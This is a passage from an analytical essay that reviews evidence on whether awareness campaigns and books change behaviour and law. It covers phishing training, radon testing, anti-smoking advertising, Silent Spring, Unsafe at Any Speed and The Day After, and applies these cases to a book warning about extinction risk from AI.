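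The effect was small partly because most employees didn't study the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. People who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later than people who left one unfinished. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because people who completed a plain page of advice showed no such improvement. But the interactive version required people to answer every question to finish, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

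In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that training had no significant effect on clicks in a randomised trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The comparison group had only 462 people, because the firm needed nearly everyone trained for legal reasons, so the trial could easily have missed a reduction of less than about four points. The result is therefore compatible with the small benefit in San Diego.

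Training might even make some people careless. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied records for 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one fake email, and so saw the lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap exists because those who clicked were already more likely to click. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that clicking did them no harm. Some designs largely avoided the problem, including pages that told people plainly how to report a suspicious email. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the adjustment may have missed other differences between the employees.

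Some studies report much larger benefits. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes an organisation that sent its staff fake phishing emails about once a month throughout 2024, alongside its regular training, and roughly halved the rate at which they fell for them. A fall over time is hard to interpret unless untrained people receive the same emails in the same months, because the later emails may have been easier to spot. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an earlier poster from Rozema and Davis's project, covered about 4,000 employees and found that interactive training raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37%, but the full trial found no significant effect.

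An employee who clicks on a phishing email has usually had a lapse of attention, whereas someone who reads a book on AI risk and doesn't write to her senator may have thought about it and decided not to. The San Diego trial is therefore better evidence about whether people absorb a warning than about whether they act on it afterwards.

### From hearing of radon to repairing the house

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Nobody can see or smell it, so a household has to test for it. If the level is high, the household has to pay for a repair, such as installing a vent pipe and a fan.

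Many people who have heard of radon have not tested for it. *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* (Maier, Hayes and Munday, 2023) cites a 2017 survey in which 52% of Canadian households outside apartments had heard of radon and 7% had tested. *Assessment of Community Awareness and Practices Concerning Indoor Air Pollutants* reports that 70% of households in Madison County, Alabama, had heard of radon, but only 7% of those had tested.

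During a campaign in the Washington, D.C. area in early 1988, a television station ran news reports on radon for about six weeks, and a supermarket chain sold test kits for $4.75, half the usual price. People bought about 100,000 kits. In *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation*, Doyle, McClelland and colleagues (1990) estimated how many single-family homes with high radon levels reached each step.

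| Step | Homes | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had a high radon level | 381,714 | – |
| Bought a test kit | 24,811 | 6.5% |
| Sent the test to the laboratory | 13,845 | 56% |
| Said they had acted | 2,043 | 15% |
| Had paid for a repair they could identify | 1,093 | 53% |
| Tested again afterwards | 376 | 34% |

Only about one affected home in 1,000 reached the last step, which is a strict standard because a repair can work even if nobody checks it. But only three in 1,000 had an identifiable repair at all. Kit buyers are a closer match for people who buy a book on AI risk, because they had already paid to learn more. Among kit buyers with high levels, 4.4% paid for a repair. That is higher than the 0.9% in the earlier invented example, but these buyers could protect their own families without anyone else's help.

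The estimates are rough. Doyle and colleagues based them on sales, laboratory records and a survey of 920 households, 77% of which replied about nine months after testing. They assumed that high readings were as common across the area as among people who chose to test, which probably overstates the number of affected homes. But they calculate that even if the share who bought kits was ten times their estimate, only 1% of affected homes would have reached the last step.

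People did respond to their own radon readings. About 12% of households with moderately high readings said they had acted, compared with 52% of those with the highest. A book on AI risk can't give each reader a measurement of their own danger. The campaign also prompted some people to act who didn't need to. Nearly a third of the households that said they had done something about radon had readings below the official threshold.

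The timing of the information may matter more than the quantity. Doyle and colleagues also surveyed 303 recent home buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, where there had been no intensive campaign. More than 40% of the homes had been tested around the time of sale, and 54% of those with high levels were then repaired. So roughly 21% of homes with high levels were repaired, against about 0.2% of those with similar readings in Washington. (The report gives 0.07% for Washington, but that appears to be the share that also tested again.) Buyers were already inspecting the house and bargaining over its faults, and estate agents often told them about radon. They may also have been more cautious than most homeowners, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of timing.

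The birth of a child is another natural time to encourage radon testing. *Increasing Residential Radon Testing Through Outreach to Families of Newborn Children* (Pillay, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pennsylvania programme that offered new parents free tests. Between 2002 and 2023, hospitals ordered 462,884 information packets, and parents requested 24,165 kits and returned 11,556. About 4,600 of the returned kits showed high radon levels. Nobody knows how many parents then repaired their homes, because the programme had to drop its follow-up survey in 2011 over privacy concerns.

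More motivated people are more likely to act. Maier and colleagues recruited 1,566 Ontario homeowners who were interested in testing for radon, and reminded them often. Of these, 1,046 tested, and 527 had levels above the World Health Organization's guideline. Of those 527, 370 answered a later survey, and 176 of them (48%) said they had taken action. If everyone who didn't answer had done nothing, the share would be 33%. Both figures are far above Washington's, but these people had volunteered for a study of radon.

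### Smoking

Advertising against smoking has the best record, even though quitting is much harder than fastening a seat belt. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began *Tips From Former Smokers*, in which people with smoking-related illnesses described what had happened to them. The advertisements also gave a phone number for free help with quitting, the kind of practical assurance that warnings should include according to the theories of threat and efficacy.

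Tim McAfee and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 smokers before and after the campaign's first 12 weeks. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31% to 35%. The researchers estimated that 1.6 million more Americans tried to quit because of the campaign and that about 100,000 of them, or roughly one in 16, would stop for good.

That survey had no comparison group, but the agency ran a randomised test the next year. It chose 67 of 190 local television markets by lottery and bought three times as much advertising there. About 39% of smokers in those markets tried to quit, against 35% elsewhere. Taxes and smoking bans are unlikely to explain the gap, because a lottery decided which places saw more advertising. Non-smokers in the markets with more advertising were also more likely to say they had talked with family or friends about the dangers of smoking (43% against 36%). MIRI hopes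 for similar conversations about AI, but it took a lot of television advertising to produce these.

Melanie Wakefield and colleagues concluded that antismoking campaigns need to run at regular intervals. They compared monthly smoking rates in Australia between 1995 and 2006 with advertising, cigarette prices and other policies. Exposing people to about four antismoking advertisements a month lowered the smoking rate by around 0.3 percentage points, as did a modest price rise.

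The effect of anti-smoking advertising is much harder to isolate over longer periods. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in the early 2020s, but during those decades governments also raised taxes, restricted cigarette advertising and banned smoking in many workplaces and bars. These measures and the anti-smoking advertising reinforced one another, since a smoker who has to go outside may be more receptive to an advertisement about quitting.

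### What a single book can offer

The table compares the campaigns with one reading of a book that asks for a letter to a legislator.

| Campaign | Repetition | Cost of the action | Feedback | Legal backing | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt advertising on cable | Nine months | A few seconds | None | None | None detected |
| Seat-belt laws | Continuous | A few seconds | Fines | Yes | Very large |
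| Phishing training in San Diego | Monthly | A moment's attention | Immediate, after a click | Required by employer | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Radon campaign in Washington | About six weeks | A cheap test, then a repair | A reading for the home | None | Repairs in 0.3% of affected homes |
| Extra antismoking advertising | Three months | Overcoming an addiction | Little | Taxes and bans already in place | 4 points more quit attempts |
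| One book on AI risk | Usually read once | Half an hour | None | None | Unknown |

A book has only one of the four features, an easy action, and the seat-belt experiments suggest that this isn't enough. Repetition and feedback don't guarantee success either, since Waller's volunteers heard their message 15 times and the hospital employees learned of their mistakes immediately. Only legal backing accompanied a very large change, but the campaigns differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of any one feature.

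Another difference is that most American smokers say they would like to quit, so an advertisement can prompt them to do what they already want to do. Many unbelted drivers did not want to wear a belt, even if they believed that belts saved lives. As in the British petition experiments, an appeal probably works best on people who already want what is being asked for.

A book holds people's attention for longer than most of these campaigns. Someone who spends ten hours reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has engaged with its argument far more than an employee engages with a training page they close after ten seconds. Authors could supply some of the missing repetition and feedback through a mailing list that tells readers when a bill is coming up and, later, whether their letters made any difference.

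### When awareness leads to a law

Supporters of awareness campaigns can reply that these studies ended too soon to measure every effect. A campaign that doesn't persuade anyone to wear a seat belt might still persuade people to accept a law requiring seat belts. Robertson's experiment couldn't have detected this effect, because a new law would have applied to households on both cables.

Such an effect could easily outweigh a direct one. Suppose that a law raises belt use from 15% to 50%, and that a campaign brings the law forward by one year. For that year, 35 more drivers in every hundred wear belts. A campaign that raised belt use by two points without a law would have to keep it there for 17.5 years to achieve as much:

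35 ÷ 2 = 17.5

American seat belt laws only partly support this reply. By 1985 most people believed that belts saved lives, which probably made the laws easier to pass and enforce. But public belief alone had not produced a law in any state before 1984, when the federal government said it would require airbags or automatic belts in new cars unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Carmakers wanted to avoid that expense, so they lobbied hard for the laws.

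There is little direct evidence on how often media campaigns change policy. *Using media to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, found only ten studies that evaluated such attempts. In one, a television talk show in Pakistan showed local health officials a documentary about mothers and newborns and asked them for commitments on camera. The evaluation relied on interviews with 20 of the 31 participants, which is weak evidence that the show changed policy.

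The reply is stronger for AI in one respect, because a law on advanced AI would mainly bind a small number of companies, whereas a seat-belt law has to change the habits of millions of drivers. The car-safety rules that followed Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* similarly bound manufacturers. Readers who tell pollsters they want AI regulated, and vote accordingly, may also have some influence on whether such a law passes, because politicians pay attention to polls and elections as well as letters. A count of letters would miss that influence.

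## Books and films that preceded laws on technology

Writers who hope a book on AI will change government policy, as Garrison Lovely does, often have *Silent Spring* in mind. Governments acted after that book, and Congress passed car-safety laws within a year of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Both books helped, but so did powerful people who were already interested in the issues, and most readers didn't have to do anything. A 1983 television film about nuclear war reached far more people than either book, but viewers' opinions on nuclear policy hardly changed.

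### Pesticides

In *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson, the most popular American nature writer of the 1950s, argued that pesticides such as DDT were poisoning wildlife and might be poisoning people. The *New Yorker* began printing excerpts on 16 June 1962, more than three months before the book came out. They disturbed President Kennedy enough that he asked his science advisers to investigate. When a reporter asked that August whether officials would look into pesticides, Kennedy said they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book" (Stoll 2012, *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*). This is unusually direct evidence that a piece of writing influenced a government, though his reply suggests that some of the work might have happened anyway.

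Velsicol, which made one of the pesticides, threatened the publisher with a libel suit, and a chemical trade association spent $25,000 on a publicity campaign against the book. In April 1963 CBS broadcast an hour-long programme in which Carson came across as calm, while an industry spokesman in a white lab coat predicted a return to the Dark Ages if people followed her. The next day Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution. Kennedy's advisers largely supported Carson in their May report, and she testified in June.

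Other events had prepared Americans for her message. Fallout from nuclear tests had made them afraid of invisible poisons, and a weedkiller had contaminated some of the 1959 cranberry crop. In 1962 they learned that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects abroad.

The ban on DDT came ten years after the book and owed less to it than people often assume. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), an account by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives figures for how much DDT Americans used each year:

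- at the peak, in 1959: about 80 million pounds
- in the early 1970s, before the ban: just under 12 million pounds
- fall before the ban: (80 − 12) ÷ 80 = 85%

DDT use in the United States peaked three years before *Silent Spring* was published. The EPA attributes the decline to insects' growing resistance, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. The book probably contributed to the public concern and the restrictions, but the Department of Agriculture had begun cutting back its own spraying in 1958.

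Environmental groups did much of the legal work. From 1967 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and others went to court to restrict DDT. EDF's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* traces the national ban to the original suit by EDF's founders, over ospreys in Suffolk County on Long Island. Carson may have inspired some of these people, but opponents of aerial spraying on Long Island had gone to court before she published her book. She based a chapter on a Dutch report she found among the documents in their case.

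President Nixon created EPA in 1970, after a large oil spill, a fire on a polluted river and the first Earth Day. In January 1971, under a court order resulting from EDF's lawsuit, the agency began proceedings to cancel DDT's remaining registrations. After hearing 125 expert witnesses, it banned nearly all remaining uses, effective December 31, 1972. Too much had happened since *Silent Spring* came out in 1962 for anyone to isolate the book's effect.

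Stoll finds that the book had a powerful effect in the United States and Sweden but much less elsewhere. In France, it sold well, reaching its third printing within six weeks, but farming interests prevented a ban on any existing pesticide. Many Europeans thought that reckless spraying was an American problem, or trusted their own regulators to prevent it.

### Cars

The Senate began its hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before *Unsafe at Any Speed* was published, according to the website Pop History Dig. Ribicoff was again the chairman, and had already championed traffic safety as governor of Connecticut, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). His staff noticed that Nader, a young lawyer, knew a great deal about the subject, and took him on as an unpaid adviser.

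Nader's book accused carmakers of putting style before safety. In February 1966 General Motors sent investigators to spy on him and look into his private life. Ribicoff held a hearing about this on 22 March, at which the company's president apologised. According to *Auto Safety Crusader Ralph Nader Testifies Before Congress*, an article on History.com, the publicity helped make the book a bestseller. Many people therefore probably read it because of the scandal, when Congress was already considering what to do.

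President Johnson signed two safety laws that September. One had the federal government set safety standards for new cars, which it had previously left to the states. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress' *Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* attributes public demand for action to both Nader's book and a report that road accidents had killed 49,000 people in 1965.

Nader's largest contribution may have been provoking General Motors. Without his book, the company would have had less reason to investigate him, and the hearings might have attracted much less attention. Authors can't count on an opponent making a similar mistake.

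The new standards also protected people who hadn't changed their behaviour. A steering column that collapses in a crash protects even a driver who has never heard of Nader and doesn't wear a seat belt.

### Nuclear war on the page and on television

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) makes an argument much like Yudkowsky and Soares's. Schell warned that a nuclear war could end the human species, and concluded that countries would have to give up nuclear weapons and much of their sovereignty. No known survey followed his readers. The campaign for a nuclear freeze began before the book, with a proposal that the arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, only about two months after the book came out.

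The screenwriter Edward Hume listed Schell's book among his main sources for *The Day After*, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). The film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the suffering of the survivors. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to between 80 and 100 million Americans.

Freeze campaigners saw the film as a chance to recruit. They obtained advance copies, wrote guides for viewing parties and set up local phone lines. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Few people who write books on AI risk could expect that much help turning interest into action.

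On the evening *The Day After* aired, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that the film didn't transform people's views of defence or nuclear war. The researchers also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a patriotic reaction that helped President Reagan.

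Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed many studies of the film's audience and found that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving an attack. They also thought about nuclear war more, though this faded within weeks. None of the 14 papers Fiske cites on policy found that the film changed what people wanted the government to do. One reason may be that about 77% of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union joined it, which left few people to persuade.

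Accounts differ on how many viewers acted. Overpeck writes that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, and that ABC reported 1,000. Fiske found no flood of calls or letters. Both could be right, because 1,000 calls would keep a switchboard busy but amount to only one for every 100,000 viewers. Some viewers called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

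Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Respondents felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. Under Witte's model, frightened people who feel helpless should avoid the subject, so the rise in intentions is surprising. The rise was larger among viewers, but many of the other changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. The publicity had evidently reached non-viewers too, which makes them a poor comparison group.

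Viewers also differed from non-viewers before they watched the film. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. It found no effect from watching the film. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, frightening messages made women more politically active and men less so. This is a reason for caution about averages, although a single experiment could easily produce such a split by chance.

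According to Fiske, antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than other people. They differed more in how often they thought about nuclear war, typically for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. They also tended to have friends and relatives who supported their activism. A film could remind people of the danger for a few weeks, but it could do little to convince them that collective action would work or to give them supportive friends and relatives.

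### What Reagan took from the film

Reagan saw *The Day After* at Camp David nearly six weeks before the public did. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023) argues that the film made the world safer, at least for a while. If so, this effect would be far larger than any measured among ordinary viewers, and it would have come mainly through Reagan.

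But in the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. In his entry for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his officials were going to "take it over". Two days later, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast to argue that the film supported the administration's approach. This may have contributed to the patriotic reaction that Crossen and colleagues found.

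The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarises the political scientist Beth Fischer's case that the Reagan administration reversed its approach to the Soviet Union in ten weeks. In a speech on 31 October, a senior official called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to the world. On 16 January, Reagan emphasised what the two countries had in common. The timing makes it harder to credit the film with the change, because Reagan had watched it three weeks before the October speech.

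Other events that autumn could have changed Reagan's mind. In early November the Soviet military nearly mistook Able Archer, a NATO exercise, for a real attack. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia that month, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In his diary entry for 18 November, Reagan described a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war and wrote that he thought Soviet leaders were paranoid about being attacked. The film might have made him take all this more seriously, but nobody can tell how much. He still sent new missiles to Europe, and more than a year passed before arms talks resumed.

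There is better evidence that the organised freeze movement worried the administration. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes McFarlane, who chaired a White House group to deal with the movement, recalling that officials feared it could weaken congressional support for new weapons and affect the 1984 election. Freeze proposals did well in state referendums in 1982, but an account from the publisher Macmillan describes the movement as declining after that. It had therefore passed its peak when *The Day After* appeared.

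This evidence partly supports Lovely's claim that the movement changed Reagan's position on arms control. But a group set up to deal with a movement may try to defeat it, so the evidence doesn't show that Reagan gave the campaigners what they wanted.

### When a campaign succeeds but the benefit is disputed

A successful campaign against a technology can leave people less safe, or at least leave specialists arguing about whether it did. Critics of *Silent Spring* blame Carson for millions of malaria deaths, but the charge is weak because the American ban on DDT exempted exports and public-health uses. Stoll writes that the World Health Organization stopped relying on DDT because overuse on farms had made mosquitoes resistant to it.

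A more serious objection is that farmers replaced DDT with pesticides that were highly toxic to people. The EPA knew this and helped run a programme to teach farmers how to handle them. The ban helped birds such as the bald eagle, which had fewer than 500 breeding pairs in the lower 48 states in 1963, but it probably made spraying crops more dangerous for some people.

The effect of a film on nuclear power is harder to judge. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear plant, opened in American cinemas in March 1979. Less than two weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The film became associated with the protests that followed, but American utilities had already been cancelling reactors because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. In West Germany, protesters had occupied a planned reactor site in 1975.

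The German anti-nuclear movement eventually got what it wanted. A government that included the Green Party agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that burning more fossil fuel in place of nuclear power had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They also concluded that the phase-out cost Germany far more than it saved in accident risk and waste disposal.

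Opponents of nuclear power reply that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed how bad an accident can be, and that giving up nuclear power encouraged Germany to build wind and solar plants sooner. The second point matters because the estimated death toll depends on what Germany would have built if it had kept nuclear power. A researcher who counted marches, votes and closed reactors would judge the campaign a great success, even if Jarvis and colleagues are right that it led to thousands of deaths.

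A treaty that stopped advanced AI could do similar hidden harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have helped cure. That harm would be small compared with the extinction Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but if they are wrong, the treaty could do more harm than good.

### A few readers with power

Kennedy and Ribicoff mattered more to Carson's cause than thousands of typical readers. Kennedy could order a scientific review, and Ribicoff could call hearings because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. Brad Sherman, who held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing in January, belonged to the minority party in the House and had no such power. A reader who controls a committee's schedule would be more useful to MIRI.

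Such readers can also take decades to have an effect. Al Gore's mother made the family read *Silent Spring* and discuss it at the dinner table. Gore later wrote that Carson was one of the reasons he became so involved in environmental issues, and he went on to make *An Inconvenient Truth*. He was 14 when the book came out, so a survey of its readers a year later would have found, at most, that it had worried him. Gore told this story in an introduction to *Silent Spring*, where he had good reason to be generous to Carson, but it still shows that a short study could miss much of a book's effect.

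Organisations turned concern into law in a way individual readers could not. The Environmental Defense Fund could bring a lawsuit, pay for expert witnesses and continue the case for years. A reader who gave it money in 1968 may have done more to restrict DDT than one who wrote several letters to Congress. If AI regulation follows the same path, a book might help its cause most by bringing donations and a few skilled recruits to a group that already has a plan.

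### The books nobody remembers

*Silent Spring* and *Unsafe at Any Speed* are famous partly because laws followed them. Judging what books can do from these two is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the successes and overlooking the failures. Stoll notes that other writers had warned about pesticides before Carson and that hardly anyone noticed. One was Murray Bookchin, whose *Our Synthetic Environment* came out a few months before *Silent Spring*.

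Even popular books may have no visible effect on the law. Günter Schwab's *Der Tanz mit dem Teufel* (*Dance with the Devil*) made some of Carson's points in 1958. It was a huge bestseller in West Germany, but the country did not pass a comprehensive environmental law until 1971.

Some books also precede laws by coincidence. Suppose that publishers bring out 400 books in 50 years, each warning about a different technology, and that Congress would have regulated 5% of those technologies within ten years of publication anyway. Then, even if none of the books had any effect:

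400 × 0.05 = 20

If 400 books warned about technologies and laws followed 20 of them, those 20 authors could claim to have changed the law, and people would probably forget most of the other 380. A fair test would list all 400 books without regard to what happened later, then compare the technologies they covered with similar ones that had no book. Even that would be difficult, because authors tend to write about dangers that are already attracting attention.

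### How closely AI resembles these cases

The table compares the conditions that campaigners faced.

| Case | Harm people could already see | Who had to change | Could one country act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring* | Dead birds and fish | Chemical companies and farmers | Yes |
| *Unsafe at Any Speed* | 49,000 road deaths a year | A handful of carmakers | Yes |
| *The Fate of the Earth* and *The Day After* | Two bombed cities, nearly 40 years earlier | The two superpowers | Not for a mutual freeze |
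| Campaigns against nuclear power | Three Mile Island, later Chernobyl | Electricity companies | Yes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Nothing on the scale the authors fear | A few AI companies and their governments | No, according to the authors |

AI is most like cars in the number of companies involved, and a company could easily investigate a critic again, as General Motors investigated Nader. But Nader could point to people who had already died, and Congress could act without other countries' agreement. Extinction from AI is more like nuclear war in both respects.

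Nuclear war is also the case in which public concern led to the least action. Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment to explain why people acted on their environmental concerns but not on their concerns about nuclear weapons. In both surveys, activists differed from other people in how effective they thought their actions would be and in what those around them did. People can recycle on their own, but they can't dismantle a missile or make an AI company's next model safe that way.

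A book on AI might have more effect than *The Day After* did. Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years when the film appeared, and most had settled opinions about them. Many people have only recently begun to think about AI, so their views on policy may be easier to change. But American voters' support for making AI risk a global priority was already almost as high in 2023 as support for a nuclear freeze was before the film.

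A book can also become influential long after publication if events seem to confirm it. Sales of *Silent Spring* in West Germany soared after huge numbers of fish died in the Rhine in 1969. A serious but survivable accident with AI could similarly send people back to *Superintelligence* or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
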